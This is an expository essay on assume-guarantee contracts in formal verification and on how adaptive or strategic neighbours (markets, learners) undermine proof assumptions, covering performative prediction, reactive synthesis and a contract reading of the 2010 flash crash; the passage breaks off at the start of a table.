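# Strategic and Adaptive Agents at the Boundary of a Verified Domain

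## What an assume-guarantee contract promises, and to whom

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Engineers use it where testing alone is too risky, such as in operating-system kernels, aircraft controllers and cryptographic libraries. Nearly every such system takes inputs from outside, whether from a sensor, a network, a price feed or a human operator, and no component behaves well for every conceivable input. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input line and receives a voltage halfway between. The circuit may then output anything, so its specification has to assume that such inputs don't occur.

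An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. Engineers prove that the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The situations the proof covers are the component's verified domain. Its boundary is the set of inputs and outputs that connect the component to systems outside the proof, and any system or person on the far side is a neighbour. Some neighbours are fixed machinery. Others are markets, attackers or AI systems owned by someone else, which may change their behaviour in response to what the component does.

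*Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) traces the conditional form to Tony Hoare's 1969 logic, which attached a precondition and a postcondition to a piece of program, and to the rules that Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published in 1981 for networks of processes. Bertrand Meyer later coined the phrase "design by contract" for an approach that the programming language Eiffel supports by letting programmers write such conditions into their code. The idea has since spread to machines in which software controls a physical process, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) covers the theory at book length.

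### The definition

A behaviour is a record of one complete run of a system, giving the value of every variable at every moment. The assumption A and the guarantee G are both sets of behaviours. A component satisfies the contract (A, G) if every behaviour it can produce that lies in A also lies in G. In symbols, M ∩ A ⊆ G, where M is the set of behaviours the component can produce.

When the assumption A fails, the component may do anything and still satisfy its contract. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) makes this explicit, as most theorists do, by adding every behaviour outside A to the guarantee G. This gives the "saturated" form of the contract, which exactly the same components satisfy. Phan-Minh considers this freedom a major drawback of the method, because the contract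 requires nothing of the component once an assumption fails, and proposes contracts that react to the failure instead.

A small example shows what a proof involves. A water tank overflows above 10 units. Its controller opens a drain whenever the level is above 8, and the drain removes 3 units per time step. The assumption is that at most 2 units flow in per step, and the guarantee is that the tank never overflows. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce a contract of this sort to two implications about a single step:

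- φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)): if the state s is safe and the input i meets the assumption, then the next state u(s, i) is safe.
- φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)): if the state is safe, then the output v(s) meets the guarantee made to neighbours.

Simple arithmetic proves the first implication for the tank. From a level of 8 or less, the tank can reach at most 10. From a level between 8 and 10, it loses at least 1 unit, so it ends at 9 or below. A tank that starts safe therefore stays safe as long as the inflow never exceeds 2, however the inflow varies. If 4 units arrive when the level is 8, the tank goes to 12 and overflows. The proof is still correct, because it only covers steps where the inflow is at most 2.

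### Joining contracts, and reasoning in a circle

Suppose the drain empties into a lower tank, which also holds 10 units. The lower tank's drain removes 4 units per step whenever its level is above 7, and its engineer has proved it safe assuming at most 3 units arrive per step. The upper tank releases at most 3 units per step as long as it does not overflow. Its guarantee therefore implies the lower tank's assumption, and both tanks are safe if the inflow at the top is at most 2 units per step. The two engineers can work in different firms and never see each other's designs.

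Two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) compose into a contract with guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ and assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), where ¬ means "everything outside". The composed assumption requires both A₁ and A₂ to hold whenever both components keep their guarantees, so the environment has to ensure only the parts of A₁ and A₂ that the components do not ensure for each other.

Now suppose the upper tank has no outside supply and instead receives half of the lower tank's discharge, pumped back up. At most 2 units return per step, as long as the lower tank does not overflow. Each tank is safe if the other is. Concluding from this that both are safe looks circular, and Abadi and Plotkin point out in *A Logical View of Composition* that the general pattern of argument is unsound.

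The circular argument works for the tanks because neither can fail unless the other has failed earlier. Both start at safe levels, so during the first step both release no more than they should. Each therefore receives no more than it should, and both levels are safe at the end of the step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Abadi and Plotkin prove the general result the same way, by induction on the length of the run, provided that each guarantee constrains a different process.

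The induction works only if a failure has a first moment, and for some properties it has none. A safety property is one that a run can violate only at some definite instant, like "the tank never overflows". Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0. Each program keeps its own variable at 0 forever if the other does, so together they keep both at 0. Each program also satisfies a second contract, that its own variable eventually equals 1 if the other variable eventually does. Neither variable ever equals 1 when the programs run together, even though neither program does anything wrong at any instant. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission".

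Even for safety properties, the interpretation of the contract matters. If (A, G) is read as a bare implication about complete runs, a run in which both tanks overflow at once satisfies both contracts, because each assumption has failed. Abadi and Lamport rule this out by requiring that a guarantee can fail only after the assumption has failed. Kanno and colleagues show that, without this requirement, local contracts together ensure the global specification exactly when every component that meets its own specification also meets its neighbours' assumptions about it, and no chain of breakable assumptions forms a loop. The looped tanks fail the second condition, so they need the stronger step-by-step property. Kanno and colleagues know of no method that builds controllers with that property for every temporal logic specification.

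Joining contracts also gives a component duties that its own task would not suggest. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose perception software can locate people to its promised accuracy only if the robot is not turning too fast, because a quick turn misaligns the camera image and the laser scan. The motion controller has to reach a dock while staying 0.40 metres from a passing worker. A controller can meet a specification that covers only this mission and still turn the robot too fast for perception to work. Unit tests with an idealised stand-in for perception will miss the fault, because the stand-in has no assumption about turning speed for the controller to violate.

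Damera and colleagues avoid this by calculating the controller's contract from the system's contract and those of the fixed components. The result, called the quotient, is the least demanding contract that ensures the whole system meets its requirement. It includes the neighbours' assumptions as obligations. The calculation works only if every fixed component already has a contract.

### Statements about time

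Assumptions and guarantees need an exact language. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. As Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, explain them, □p requires p to hold at every step from now on, ◇p requires it to hold at some point in the future, and ○p requires it at the next step. Two requirements for a shared printer show how they work:

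- □¬(grant₁ ∧ grant₂): the printer never serves two users at once.
- □(request → ◇grant): every request is eventually granted.

The first is a safety property, since a single double grant violates it. The second is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record can refute it, because the grant might still come later. Adding a deadline, such as "within five seconds", turns it into a safety property, which is one reason engineers like deadlines. Kanno et al. and Damera et al. both use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical thresholds and time limits. The upper tank's contract needs only the □ operator. It assumes □(inflow ≤ 2) and guarantees □(level ≤ 10).

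### Neighbours with goals

The assumption in a contract defines which of a neighbour's behaviours are allowed and which are forbidden, but the contract doesn't explain why the neighbour would keep to the allowed ones. Game theory offers an explanation for neighbours that have goals.

A strategy is a rule for what an agent does after every possible history. A best response is a strategy that earns an agent the most, given everyone else's strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. For example, suppose two shops use pricing programs that each choose a high or a low price. The table shows both shops' profits for the day, with shop A's first.

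| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A prices low** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B prices high, A earns 3 by matching and 4 by undercutting. If B prices low, A earns 0 by pricing high and 1 by pricing low. A low price is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B, so both price low in the only equilibrium. Both would earn more at high prices, but each could then gain 1 by undercutting.

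Histories start to matter when the shops meet every day. Suppose each follows the rule "price high until the other prices low, then price low for good". A shop that undercuts gains 1 today and loses 2 on every later day. If a profit tomorrow is worth at least a third as much as the same profit today, the two rules form an equilibrium with high prices, the opposite of the earlier prediction, even though the daily payoffs are the same.

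Most work on contracts does not need to account for strategic behavior, because one designer controls all the parts. Dewes and Dimitrova consider three vehicles serving a construction site. A single formula scores the whole team, with half the weight on the shared task and a sixth on each vehicle's own requirements. The contract can specify which vehicle travels in bad weather. Dewes and Dimitrova contrast such cooperative agents with non-cooperative ones, for which Nash equilibria are central. A designer has no comparable control over the prices at a rival's shop.

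### Contracts in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Contracts play a part in the AI safety proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system because testers may miss serious failures. The paper proposes that such systems carry a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, relative to the world model, the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not.

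The safety proof holds only relative to a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. This set is an assumption in the contract sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside it. They also show how an error in the model affects the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, where ε has to come from outside the proof. A system proved safe relative to the model then stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37% when ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand.

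A single proof about a large AI system would be unmanageable, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting the proof into obligations on separate components, with contracts at the interfaces. The British research funder ARIA has taken up the approach in its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million in funding. The plan has changed since 2024. In May 2026 Nora Ammann wrote in the second version of the programme's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on putting powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning into tools with which AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs at scale, and turned first to cybersecurity.

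Ammann wants one team to be able to build on a component that another organisation has verified, relying on that organisation's proof. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the "surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit.

Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funds, prove a rule for joining such components. The wiring is sound if the components' guarantees imply the whole system's guarantee, and if those guarantees, together with the whole system's assumption, imply each component's assumption. The rule discharges the assumptions that components make about one another, but the whole system's assumption remains, and it concerns whatever the finished system interacts with.

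An assumption about another verified component is backed by that component's proof. The lower tank's engineer can count on an inflow of at most 3 because the upper tank's engineer proved it, and anyone can check the proof. No contract binds a market, an attacker or another firm's AI, so an assumption about one of them has to rest on theory or observation. The belief that a rival shop will price low, for example, depends on the payoff table being right and the rival playing its best response. Observed behavior can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles by a self-driving car are weak evidence of safety next year if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

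## Fixed, reactive, adaptive and strategic neighbours

Observations of a neighbour support an assumption only if the neighbour goes on behaving as it did. Whether it will depends on how its behaviour responds to the component. Write o for the signals the component sends across the boundary and i for the signals that come back. There are four cases:

- A fixed neighbour behaves the same whatever the component does, so i does not depend on o. Rain falling into a tank varies a lot, but never because of the tank.
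- A reactive neighbour follows a rule i = f(o) that never changes. A pipe that carries more water when a valve opens wider is reactive.
- An adaptive neighbour also responds to o, but its experience of the component changes the rule f. Drivers who grow bolder after months among cautious self-driving cars are adaptive.
- A strategic neighbour has a goal and chooses i to serve it, taking into account how the component will act. A shop that sets today's price by predicting its rival's response is strategic.

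Strictly speaking, a program that learns is also an unchanging rule whose input is its entire history, so the distinction between reactive and adaptive neighbours is a practical one. If an engineer sends a neighbour the same signals in January and in June, a reactive neighbour responds the same way both times, while an adaptive neighbour may respond differently because of what the component did in between.

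Some neighbours are harder to classify, such as a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19°C in a building where a verified program controls the ventilation. The thermostat is reactive. The goal of keeping the room warm belongs to its designer, and the thermostat does not predict what the ventilation will do next. A thermostat that learned the household's habits would be adaptive.

A spam filter whose owner retrains it every week is reactive between retrainings, because it gives the same message the same verdict. Over a year it is adaptive, because messages from a verified mailing program become part of its training data. It is not strategic as long as retraining only reduces errors on past mail. But if the filter's engineers choose its settings by predicting how senders will reword their messages, the engineers and the filter together are a strategic neighbour.

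A chess engine is strategic without being adaptive. It picks moves by working out the opponent's best replies, but with the same settings it can play its thousandth game exactly as it played its first. Testing shows how it differs from a thermostat, because random play rarely reaches the one position that a chess program handles badly, while a good engine steers towards it.

A crowd of traders can contain a mixture of types, and it can adapt even if no trader in it does. Traders whose fixed rules lose money eventually run out of it, so the surviving rules account for a growing share of trading. The market is practically fixed for someone selling ten shares, but not for a fund selling a million. A neighbour's label therefore depends as much on the component and the time span as on the neighbour itself.

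### Why old observations stop counting

The case against relying on past behaviour has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers established the assumption by watching the neighbour alongside an old component, or alongside none.
2. The neighbour's behaviour depends on what the component does.
3. Deployment puts in place a component that behaves differently.
4. Therefore the observations no longer support the assumption.

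The conclusion concerns evidence. The assumption may still be true, but nobody has good reason to believe that the proof applies.

Premise 2 is false for a fixed neighbour, so its past behaviour is still valid evidence. With a reactive neighbour, engineers can update the evidence by measuring its response to every output the new component might produce. With an adaptive neighbour, those measurements go out of date. A strategic neighbour can respond to the announcement of the component alone, and it can behave well during a trial if that serves its goal. Trials with the new component weaken premise 1, but a small trial shows only how the neighbour treats a component used on a small scale.

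Economists know this argument as the Lucas critique. In the early 1970s they compared government policies using large statistical models of the form yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ), where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policies, ε stands for random shocks and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. For each policy, they changed x and kept θ fixed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, and that those decisions depend on what people expect.

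Household spending was one of his examples. In the theory he used, people spend a share of their lasting income, which they estimate from a weighted average of past income. The best weights depend on how much of the variation in income is lasting and how much is temporary. A policy that changes this mix also changes the weights, which the economist has estimated and is holding constant.

Lucas argued that even a perfect estimate of the old θ would fail, because the true θ is different after the policy changes. He also denied that good short-term forecasts were evidence for the models. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which helps with next quarter's forecast but doesn't show the long-run effect of a new policy. Modelling change over time would not have helped either. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the models Lucas criticised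 were already dynamic. Some engineers and economists at the time were asking whether the control theory that guides aircraft could also control inflation.

The argument has at least two exceptions. One is an assumption that rests on a physical limit. If the pipe feeding the verified tank can carry only 2 units of water per step, the person at the pump cannot exceed that rate, whatever they intend or learn, so they cannot make the tank overflow. Engineers must still check that the limit is physical and will stay in place. Someone may fit a wider pipe, and a limit on human reaction time stops applying once a program takes over the job.

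The other exception is an assumption that already allows every strategy the neighbour could use. It needs no evidence about behaviour. A program selling shares priced at 100 can refuse any offer below 98. It will then never lose more than 2% on a sale, whatever the buyers do, but it may sell nothing. Usually, the more behaviour an assumption allows, the weaker the component's guarantees. "Every strategy" means every strategy the model can express, which may leave out things a real neighbour can do.

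### A seller that moves its own market

Suppose a program has to sell a large holding. Its engineers have proved that the price falls by at most 2% if the program sells no more than 40% of the buyers' depth each minute. Depth is the number of units that buyers are ready to take near the current price. The engineers measured a depth of 1,000 units before the program started, so it sells 400 units per minute.

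Suppose buyers withdraw 1.5 units of depth for every unit the program sells. Sales of 400 then reduce depth to 1,000 − 600 = 400. The program is selling 100% of the depth, and the proof no longer applies.

A rate of s units is consistent with the assumption if s ≤ 0.4 × (1,000 − 1.5s), which gives s ≤ 250. At 250, depth is 625, and 40% of 625 is 250. An obvious way to look for this rate is to measure depth again each minute and sell 40% of the latest figure:

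| Minute | Units sold | Depth while selling | Share of depth sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 2 | 160 | 760 | 21% |
| 3 | 304 | 544 | 56% |
| 4 | 218 | 674 | 32% |
| 5 | 269 | 596 | 45% |

The rate settles at 250, and each minute's error is 0.6 times the previous one, in the opposite direction. Although the program converges to a safe rate, it exceeds its 40% limit in every odd-numbered minute, by a shrinking amount. A more careful program could start at zero and move only halfway to each new estimate. It would sell 200, 240 and 248 units in its first three minutes of trading and never exceed 250.

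If buyers withdraw 3 units for every unit sold, there is still a consistent rate, of about 182. Re-measuring does not find it. Sales of 400 drive depth to zero, so the program stops selling, depth returns to 1,000, and the program sells 400 again. The rate alternates between 400 and 0 forever. The tipping point is a withdrawal of 2.5 units, where each error is exactly as large as the one before. (The selling program involved in the 2010 flash crash also tied its pace to a market measurement.)

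These buyers are reactive. The assumption failed even though they don't learn or pursue goals. Since their rule is constant, the engineers could measure it and replace "depth is 1,000" with "depth is at least 1,000 minus 1.5 times sales". They could then prove, before the first sale, that selling 250 is safe. Adaptive buyers would invalidate this proof if they got used to the program and began to withdraw 3 units per unit sold instead of 1.5. Sales of 250 would then leave a depth of 250, and the program would again be selling all of it. Strategic buyers who had heard about the program could withdraw before it sold anything and wait for a lower price.

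### Retraining until the forecast comes true

Machine learning researchers study this loop as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The worry that a prediction can invalidate itself is older than machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would do so by changing the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both range from 0 to 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a plot of one against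 the other must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) treats the same problem as central to the Lucas critique.

Perdomo and colleagues extend the idea to models with many parameters. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it itself produces:

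θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model on the data that results from its use gives the same model. For the selling program, θ is the predicted depth. The program sells 0.4θ, which makes the actual depth 1,000 − 0.6θ. The prediction is stable when it equals the actual depth, which happens at θ = 625.

The main theorem uses three numbers to give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. The sensitivity ε bounds how far the data shift when θ moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, and the smoothness β bounds how fast the slope of the loss changes. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The selling program has ε = 0.6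 when buyers withdraw 1.5 units and ε = 1.2 when they withdraw 3, which matches what happened in each case.

Retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions isn't met. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0, as it did for the seller with nervous buyers, but here no stable prediction exists. Such jumps occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

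Even when the conditions for convergence hold, retraining reaches a stable point only in the limit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that practitioners stop once the updates become small. That is reasonable for a forecaster, but a program with a hard limit also needs a margin, such as selling 240 units instead of 250.

Using the theorem still requires evidence about the neighbour, because someone has to establish ε. The framework also requires D to stay the same over time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. In the terms used here, it treats the population as reactive, though a reactive population can include people with goals. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who alter their details to look more creditworthy, weighing the benefit against the cost of the change, and who always respond to the same model in the same way.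 *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts performative prediction, which assumes that people's responses vary smoothly, with most other work on the subject, which makes assumptions about what people want. Either kind of assumption can be wrong, and neither covers a population that changes its response with experience unless someone adds that experience to the model.

A stable model can still be a bad one. The bank's forecasts of default may be accurate because its interest rates cause the defaults. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss once its effect on the data is included. For a verified component, stability would mean only that the assumption is true where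 the system settles. Whether that state is desirable depends on what the component guarantees.

When the response is stronger, stable models can be very hard to find. Retraining converges when ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that when ρ is just above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly. They also prove that any method based on retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. The seller avoids this difficulty because it has only one number to find.

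### Several learners at once

One of these selling programs would settle down if it were alone in a market where buyers withdraw 1.5 units for each unit sold. Two of them together sell 800 units in the first minute, and depth falls to zero. Both stop, depth recovers to 1,000, and each sells 400 units again.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, prove a convergence condition for such cases. Each learner i has a sensitivity εᵢ, which measures how far its data shift when all the learners' models change. Retraining converges if the square root of the sum of (εᵢβᵢ/γ)² over all learners is below 1. This number is 0.6 for one seller and 1.2 for two. An engineer who tests one program alone would measure 0.6 and correctly conclude that it converges, but it would stop converging once a competitor installed the same software.

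Narang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. At a performatively stable equilibrium, no learner can improve its model on the data it currently sees. At a Nash equilibrium, no learner can improve even after accounting for how a new model would change the data. The two usually differ. Adaptive learners simply retrain, and look for a performatively stable equilibrium, while strategic learners anticipate their own influence on the data and look for a Nash equilibrium. Narang and colleagues can find Nash equilibria efficiently only under considerably stricter conditions than they need for performatively stable ones.

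Slower learning helps, up to a point. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several agents that predict the same outcome and shift it as they do so, such as hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. With small enough updates the agents converge. But for any fixed size of update, there are settings in which a large enough combined influence makes the system chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction is impossible. Each fund may be as cautious as before. The market has just acquired too many of them. (Learning agents can also cycle without being chaotic.)

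Farina and Perdomo reach a more hopeful result by requiring less. They consider any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss is eventually no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Picking at random each time from all the models such a learner has used gives a mixture that becomes stable, with no assumption about how the population responds. The result extends to several learners.

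The stability holds on average over the mixture, so it is a poor fit for a guarantee that has to hold every minute. In the earlier example of a single seller whose buyers withdraw 3 units, the seller swings between selling 400 units and 0 when it uses only its latest depth measurement. If it instead averages all its past measurements, including the original 1,000, it sells 400, 200, 187, 184 and 183 units, approaching the consistent rate of about 182. This kind of averaging has no regret, but all of those rates are above the consistent one, so the program's assumption is false every minute.

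### Components that make their own assumptions false

The selling program makes its own assumption false by accident. When a program searches for ways to satisfy a contract, the search may select for making the assumption false. This happens in reactive synthesis, where an algorithm builds a system that satisfies a specification. The usual specification is "assumption implies guarantee", which is true whenever the assumption is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team gets injured, and who can keep the promise either by winning or by injuring a player.

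Their main example has a system that receives requests r and issues grants g:

- Assumption: □◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g)). Requests keep coming forever, and after each request there is no other until a grant arrives. (The operator W, "weak until", also allows the grant never to arrive, in which case there must never be another request.)
- Guarantee: □(r → ○g). A grant follows every request at the next step.

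A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment either makes another without receiving a grant, which breaks the second half of the assumption, or never makes another, which breaks the first half. The assumption fails either way, so the implication is true. The specification gives a synthesis algorithm no basis for choosing a useful system over this one.

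Abadi and Lamport's rule that a guarantee may fail only after the assumption has failed would block this trick. So would a similar rule in GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is comparatively fast. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Ignoring the first request breaks the guarantee one step later, before the environment has violated an assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that a small change to the specification makes the rule ineffective. If the guarantee requires only that every request is eventually granted, □(r → ◇g), no single step breaks it, so the system can again get away with never granting.

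They propose four goals for a synthesised system, and standard synthesis meets only the first:

- "Be Correct!" The system meets its guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions.
- "Don't be Lazy!" It meets them as well as it can even when the assumptions fail. Consider a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, its contract lets it stop serving all of them. Slower service would be better.
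- "Never Give Up!" If the system can't ensure a guarantee in the worst case, it tries anyway, since the worst case may not happen. The same flight control system might cope with far more planes if they don't all declare emergencies together.
- "Cooperate!" Where possible, it allows or helps the environment to meet the assumptions.

The never-granting system violates the fourth goal, and there are several partial repairs. In 2013, D'Ippolito and colleagues required a system to be "assumption preserving", meaning that it never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions. A weaker "best effort" version allows a system to do so if no other system achieving the guarantee could have avoided it. They also suggest testing the specification itself by swapping the roles and asking whether the environment could meet the assumption no matter what the system did. The request-and-grant example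 fails this test because the environment can do nothing about a system that never grants. Bloem and colleagues consider the test rather strong, since many reasonable assumptions need some cooperation from the system.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) builds the requirement into the algorithm, which rejects any strategy that succeeds by stopping the environment from meeting its assumptions.

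Chatterjee and Henzinger's assume-guarantee synthesis, from 2007, designs two processes together and requires each to work with any replacement for the other that meets the other's specification. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, one process has to send a signal repeatedly, but never in two consecutive steps, and the second has to repeat each signal one step later. If the first signals every third step, the second could follow a fixed timetable, but this would fail if someone replaced the first process with one that signals every second step. Assume-guarantee synthesis rejects this solution and accepts only a second process that reads the signal and copies it.

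This requirement is a good defence against relying on behaviour that a neighbour doesn't guarantee, but it can be too strict. If the second process must also never stay silent for two steps in a row, pairs of processes that work together still exist, but no solution works under every permitted replacement, because the first process may signal less often. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches, and none met all four goals.

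Most of these repairs are for neighbours that would meet the assumption if the component let them. That is reasonable when the neighbour is another part of the same machine, built by people who want the whole to work. A neighbour with its own goals may be able to meet the assumption and still choose not to. Even if the selling program holds its rate at 250 and lets buyers keep a depth of 625, some buyers may do better by leaving.

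## Markets as neighbours: flash crashes and trading feedback

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, buyers left the market while an automated program was selling stock-index futures on an exchange in Chicago. Within minutes the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points. CNNMoney (2010) estimated that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. Prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, and traders named the episode the flash crash.

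Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after it and a final report on 30 September. Electronic exchanges record every order, so the investigators could reconstruct parts of the crash second by second.

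### Twenty minutes in the futures market

The program was selling E-mini S&P 500 futures. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or about $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. An investor who owns shares can sell these futures as protection, because if the index falls, the profit on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with markets already falling over the European debt crisis, the asset manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* carried a statement from the firm. The program's only rule was to aim for 9% of the trading volume, measured over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

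No trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year. The same firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas the entire sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

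High-frequency traders, which use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They soon held about 3,300 E-mini contracts, and as a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand. Some long-term investors bought too, and so did arbitrageurs, who bought futures and sold the matching shares at the same moment, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

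Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000, about a third of the market's volume. The selling program measured the higher volume and sold faster. The futures price fell about 3% in those three minutes, according to the passages of the final report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

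By 2:45 hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 of them, or 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly selling the contracts back and forth to one another, which the investigators called "hot potato" trading. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

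The price fell fastest at the end. Duffy (2010), who led the exchange's parent company, CME Group, testified to the US Senate that it dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had been a quarter of a point for most of the hour, but it widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers entered new orders, and the price began to rise when trading resumed. The selling program ran until about 2:51 and sold its remaining contracts as the price recovered.

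Shares had a second crisis just as the futures were recovering. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors, and many of these systems stopped at once. Daly notes in *The Telltale Trade* that firms which normally filled small investors' orders with their own money began sending some of those orders to the exchanges instead. Some of the orders met "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000 that market makers post to satisfy a rule and never expect to trade on. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

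### The program as a contract

Nobody had written a contract for the selling program, but its logic is easy to reconstruct. The asset manager wanted to sell without pushing the price down much, so the program should never sell more than buyers were ready to take and keep. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, V the market's volume in a minute, and D the number of contracts that buyers will take near the current price and hold on to:

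- Rule: sₜ = 0.09 Vₜ₋₁.
- Assumption: Dₜ ≥ 0.09 Vₜ₋₁.
- Guarantee: sₜ ≤ Dₜ.

The guarantee follows from the first two lines. The second is a hidden assumption that volume is a sign of willing buyers. This is reasonable on most days, since a busy market usually has many people who want to own what they buy. But V counts every resale, so a contract that passes through ten firms in a minute adds ten to V and at most one to D.

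On 6 May, high trading volume did not mean high liquidity. High-frequency traders exchanged 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, which allowed the program to sell 12,600 more, although those traders were net sellers. During the whole fall, from 2:32 to 2:45, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The final report warned that high volume is an unreliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are moving fast.

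The program's own sales also raised the volume it was measuring. A program that follows volume sells faster when its sales cause more trading, whereas the seller in the previous section slowed down when its sales drove buyers away, because it tied its pace to the buyers' depth.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose other participants trade 20,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells adds k contracts to the volume, counting the sale itself and all the resales after it. Then

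sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (20,000 + k sₜ).

The program starts at 1,800 contracts a minute in every case. What happens next depends on k:

| Volume added per contract sold (k) | Rate of selling | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
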